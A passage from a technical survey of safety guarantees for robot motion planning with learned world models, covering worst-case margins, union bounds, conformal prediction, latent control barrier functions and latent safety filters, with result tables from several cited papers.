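If $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and $L = 1.1$, a plan must satisfy $h(\hat x_{20}) \ge 0.57$ to be safe whatever the error. A one-step filter needs a margin of only 0.01, because it restarts from a measured state at every step. The whole-plan constraint would rule out passing through a 1 m wide corridor at step 20, even for a point-sized robot.

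The one-step filter still needs a barrier that is valid for the real robot. A backup barrier based on 20 simulated braking steps relies on the same model, so it is subject to the model's long-range error. If the barrier is valid but the filter leaves out the margin, the robot satisfies $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)h(x_k) - \varepsilon$, so $h$ can fall towards $-\varepsilon/\gamma$ ($-0.05$ at $\gamma = 0.2$) but not below it.

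Feedback shrinks the margin for a whole plan by lowering $L$. If a tracking controller steers the robot back towards the plan strongly enough to reduce $L$ from 1.1 to 0.9, the bound never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L) = 0.1$, however long the plan is. The planner must reserve some of the motors' capacity for these corrections.

Replanning resets the error to zero, but it does not automatically shrink the margin. The shifting proof for MPC reuses the rest of the old plan. If the robot arrives 0.01 m from $\hat x_1$, the old inputs may take it $0.01 \times 1.1^{k-1}$ metres away from the old waypoint $k$. For the old plan to remain valid after every such shift, its margin must grow by these amounts from one waypoint to the next, again reaching 0.57 m at step 20. A planner that can reach its terminal set in five steps needs a margin of only 0.06 m. Replanning also allows a smaller margin if the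 designer gives up the guarantee that a next plan exists.

### Small risks over many steps

A worst-case error bound for a neural network is hard to obtain, so many researchers aim for a probabilistic guarantee instead. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances of each failure. A planner can therefore guarantee 95% safety over 50 steps by limiting the risk at each step to $0.05/50 = 0.1\%$. The bound holds however the failures depend on each other, but the per-step limit is stricter than necessary when failures cluster, for instance when a slippery floor causes failures at every step in one run out of twenty.

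About 3,000 independent test samples without a violation support a safety rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were only 99.9%, the chance of no violation in $n$ independent samples would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 2{,}995$. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so 3,000 of them do not count as 3,000 samples.

Even a 0.1% risk of violation per executed step is poor over a long run. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Using the union bound to guarantee 95% safety over 1,000 steps requires each step to be 99.995% safe, and supporting that figure takes about 60,000 samples without a violation.

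### Conformal prediction for whole trajectories

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound on new ones without assuming a shape for the error distribution. Researchers run the model on $n$ held-out cases, give each case an error score and sort the scores. For a failure probability $\delta$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, which for $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is the 91st smallest. A new case scores at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it is exchangeable with the held-out cases, meaning that reordering all the cases does not change their joint distribution.

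This probability is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. With 100 independent calibration scores and a 90% target, true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) score each planning problem by the largest distance between the predicted and true trajectories at any step. They enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal by a threshold derived from these scores. Because the planner chooses its own inputs, in theory they take the worst score over all input sequences that solve the problem under the model, but in practice they take the worst over ten such sequences.

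They tested a car that was 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted, and a drone that was subject to random disturbances and modeled by a neural network. With 100 calibration problems, coverage exceeded the target at every level from 30% to 90%, partly because the method scored the worst of ten sequences but executed only one. Without a margin, about 55% of the plans returned for the drone reached the goal without a collision. With a margin, that share rose from about 80% at the lowest target to 100% at the highest. As the margin grew, the planner found plans for fewer problems. The method is conservative partly because it gives the first waypoint the same margin as the last.

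*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) lets the margin grow along the plan by dividing each error by the largest training error at that step. Its planner uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent changes under a sequence of actions. A second network converts the predicted latents into vehicle positions, and a third marks unsafe areas in the current image. The calibration uses 1,000 trajectories and a 95% target, over horizons of 4.8 to 6.4 seconds.

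The planner samples action sequences and averages them, with less noise in each round. A shield cuts each sample at the last point from which the vehicle can still stop safely, allowing for the calibrated error, and then adds the stop. It does the same to the final average. The vehicles had to park in 96 scenarios per task.

| Success rate | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
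|---|---|---|---|
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without the error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Penalty on learned safety score | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

The full method had no violations in 288 runs, which puts its violation rate in similar scenarios below about 1% with 95% confidence. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer runs were unsafe. The margin raised the success rate, partly because an unsafe run counts as a failure.

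### How replanning strains the guarantee

The theorem of Kim and colleagues covers a plan executed without replanning, but in their tests the vehicle replanned every 0.2 s. One parking manoeuvre took 25.4 s, or about 127 plans. To guarantee 95% coverage of all 127 by the union bound, the risk per plan could be at most about 0.04%. A finite threshold at that level requires at least 2,539 calibration trajectories.

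More data would not restore exchangeability, because the calibration trajectories followed recorded actions of experts and controllers, while the planner searches for actions with a low predicted cost. If about ten of 192 sampled plans (5%) have errors outside their margins, the planner will favour one whose error makes a blocked shortcut look clear. Kim and colleagues state that their coverage does not hold for all candidates at once, and assume that the selected plan is exchangeable with the calibration data. Each new plan also starts from a state that earlier plans and errors helped to produce.

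*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates the one-step error of a world model, with a risk of $\delta/H$ per step as in the union bound. Its MPC program computes a feedback controller together with the plan. The program propagates the calibrated errors through this controller to get a tube, a set of possible latents at each step, and requires the whole tube to satisfy the constraints. The latent stays in the tube for the whole horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the linearised calculation of the tube is robustly correct and every error during execution is exchangeable with the calibration errors. To make exchangeability more plausible, the paper calibrates on randomised runs and keeps the tube within the region that most calibration latents occupy.

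The theorem shows that the latent state lies in the tube. Whether this means the robot is physically safe depends on a learned classifier, which is calibrated separately on images of violations. The controller was compared with a version that had the same constraints but no tubes.

| Task | Safe, with tubes | Safe, without | Safe and reached goal, with tubes | Safe and reached goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
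| Move a cube below a height limit | 94.3% | 30.6% | 94.3% | 27.8% |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69.4% | 88.6% | 61.1% |
| Two-joint arm with an angle limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |

The tubes made a large difference in two of the three tasks and increased solving time by less than 10%. Each task had 35 start and goal pairs, so a perfect score implies a safety rate of at least about 92%, with 95% confidence.

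Two other approaches allow for data that change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) studies a planner whose behaviour affects how the people or robots around it move. Coverage fell below the 90% target with one-time calibration and with standard conformal prediction, but a robust version with an allowance for each policy update met the target in both case studies. *CoCoNav* (2026), a planner for robots in crowds, adjusts its threshold while the robot moves and bounds the long-run share of errors that fall outside the predicted region. Even if that share is 10%, ten misses could occur in a row, for example while the robot passes through a crowded doorway.

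Coverage can also meet its target on average while being dangerously low in a subgroup. In tests reported in *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026), several methods reached their 90% target overall but fell below it for free motion and exceeded it for motion in contact. Calibrating separately for each type of contact restored 90% coverage in each. The safety result in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) assumes coverage for every fixed initial state, which is stronger than the average coverage that standard conformal prediction provides.

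### Learning a barrier in a latent space

A barrier can also act directly on the latent variable. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) compresses the joint angles and hand position of a seven-joint arm into seven numbers, $z$. Its planner moves $z$ towards the goal by gradient descent and decodes every intermediate $z$ into a waypoint. Each optimisation step is therefore also a step along the path, so a barrier condition between consecutive steps limits how fast the arm approaches an obstacle.

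The barrier $B(z,o)$ is a neural network, where $o$ gives the position, height and radius of a cylindrical obstacle. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}\big[\max(0,\,1-B)\big] + \mathbb E_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\max(0,\,1+B)\big] + \mathbb E_{\text{steps}}\big[\max\big(0,\,(1-\gamma)B(z_k)-B(z_{k+1})\big)\big].$$

The first two terms push $B$ above 1 at safe configurations and below $-1$ at colliding ones. The third pushes $B$ to satisfy the discrete barrier condition on steps recorded from a planner that ignores obstacles. These terms conflict whenever that planner steps from a safe configuration into an obstacle, because the barrier condition then requires $B$ to be positive at a colliding configuration.

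During planning, the planner applies a capped correction along the gradient of $B$ to any step that violates the condition. Ravula and Ramesh prove nothing about the corrected plan, but they checked the decoded waypoints in a separate geometric simulator, with 500 scenarios per setting. The results with one fixed obstacle follow.

| Decay rate $\gamma$ | Steps corrected | Reached goal | No collision | Both |
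|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.2 | 37.9% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| 1 | 19.7% | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

The best result, 75.6%, beat the best of 35 settings of a collision classifier by 12 percentage points. In the first row, $\gamma = 0$, so the barrier value is not allowed to fall and a plan that starts clear of the obstacle should never hit it. Yet 11.8% of plans did, which shows that the learned barrier is not a safety certificate. Errors in the barrier and in the capped, linear correction must account for these collisions.

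The success rate was 83.8% when the obstacle could stand in one of four positions, but only 33.0% with random obstacles. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this drop partly to training on steps from the uncorrected planner rather than the one that uses the barrier. The corrected planner often reached points with negative $B$, where the condition requires little. At the best setting, $\gamma = 0.05$, a violation must shrink by only 5% per step, so halving it can take 14 steps, and every waypoint on the way may be in collision.

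### Latent safety filters on world models

When a robot works from camera images, people may be unable to write down $h$, but they can still label images that show failures, such as a spilled bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier on such labels and then solves the Hamilton–Jacobi problem inside the world model. The latent state in one experiment had 544 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so the paper uses reinforcement learning to approximate the value function. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains, but only according to the world model. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user set a new constraint at run time by supplying an image of what to avoid.

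The main weakness of latent safety filters is that they depend on futures imagined by a world model, both in training and in use, and the model can hallucinate in situations its training data did not cover (*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, 2025).

Early latent filters switched abruptly between the task policy and a backup policy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that these filters' value functions make poor barriers because the failure classifier gives almost the same output everywhere except at the edge of failure. The value function is therefore flat too and does not show which of two actions is safer. They penalise steep gradients in the classifier and train the value function on the task policy's actions as well as the backup policy's. Their filter scores up to 7,600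 candidate actions in about 10 ms and picks an acceptable one close to the planned action.

When a real arm had to lift an open bag of sweets, the unfiltered diffusion policy spilled them in 62% of 60 trials and succeeded in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill but succeeded in only 38%, because the arm often stalled. The smooth barrier prevented every spill and succeeded in 80%. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the learned components rule out a formal guarantee. The learned barrier of Neural Shield-VIMPC has the same limitation.

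### When a latent certificate holds for the real robot

A proof about the latent applies to the robot only if the encoder keeps the information that matters for safety. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the largest gap between the latent's true motion and the model's prediction, and shows how much this gap reduces the safety margin. It also requires that no unsafe state has the same latent as a state in the certified set.

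*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when that requirement fails. The state has two parts, $p$ and $q$, and the encoder keeps $p$ but drops $q$, which grows exponentially and never affects $p$. The system is safe while $h = 1 - p - q$ is nonnegative, and $p$ stays at zero. If $q$ starts at zero, the system is always safe, but if $q$ starts at 0.01, it grows as $0.01\,e^t$ and the system becomes unsafe after about 4.6 seconds. The latent is identical in both cases and the latent model is exact, so no monitor that uses only the latent and the inputs can detect the failure.

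They also prove a positive result. Let $\phi$ be a latent barrier whose gradient is at most $G$ and which satisfies $\dot\phi \ge -c\,\phi$ under the latent model. Let $\varepsilon_z$ bound the error in the latent's predicted velocity, and let $D$ be the largest drop in true safety, from a chosen reference state, among reachable states with the same latent. If $\phi$ does not exceed the true $h$ at the reference states, and the system starts with $\phi \ge -G\varepsilon_z/c$, then

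$$h(x_t) \ \ge\ -\left(\frac{G\,\varepsilon_z}{c} + D\right)\qquad\text{for all } t .$$

Neither term grows with the horizon, because the controller keeps encoding the robot's real state. The bound is negative, like $-\varepsilon/\gamma$ for the one-step filter, so the designer has to build the margin into the barrier and recheck the barrier condition. Both constants are worst cases over all reachable states, and computing $D$ requires the true state that the encoder was supposed to replace. $D$ showed which of the learned cart-pole encoders gave a useful bound, but the model error did not.

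Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the effect of lost information in a maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a randomly placed block. They calibrated three filters to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions. The first used the world model's own latent, the second used a latent trained jointly on prediction and safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

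| Latent | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three came close to the 2% target, but the world model's latent contained almost no information about the block, even though the camera images showed it. Its filter met the target because most hazards involved walls. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

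The bound applies to one action at a time. Over an episode of 60 actions, the union bound on the risk is 120%, which guarantees nothing. The calibration also used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to the planner's own actions for future work.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | Model | Barrier or constraint | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin along a plan | Known bounds on the one-step error and its growth | Exact $h$ that changes at a bounded rate | Exact current state |
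| Conformal margin for whole trajectories (Natraj and colleagues) | Deviations exchangeable with calibration, for any plan the planner may choose | Exact obstacles and goal | Exact initial state |
| Conformal shield (Kim and colleagues) | Selected plan exchangeable with calibration; no replanning | Known physical constraints and a valid initial backup plan | Unsafe areas never underestimated |
| Per-step conformal tubes (Nath and colleagues) | Errors in execution exchangeable with calibration; tubes computed correctly | Learned classifier, calibrated separately | Latent retains what matters for safety |
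| One-step conformal filter (Mootz and colleagues) | Hazards exchangeable with calibration | Backup policy that keeps a recoverable state recoverable | Any fixed encoder, but a poor one refuses more safe actions |
| Transfer from latent to robot (Mootz and colleagues) | Bounded error at every reachable state | Valid latent barrier that does not overstate safety at the reference states | Bounded loss of safety information |

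The risks in different columns add up. If a robot's motion stays within its margin with 95% probability and its obstacle map is correct with 95% probability, the union bound guarantees only a 90% probability that both hold. JEPA-Shield gets the first probability from its calibration but does not yet have a way to obtain the second.
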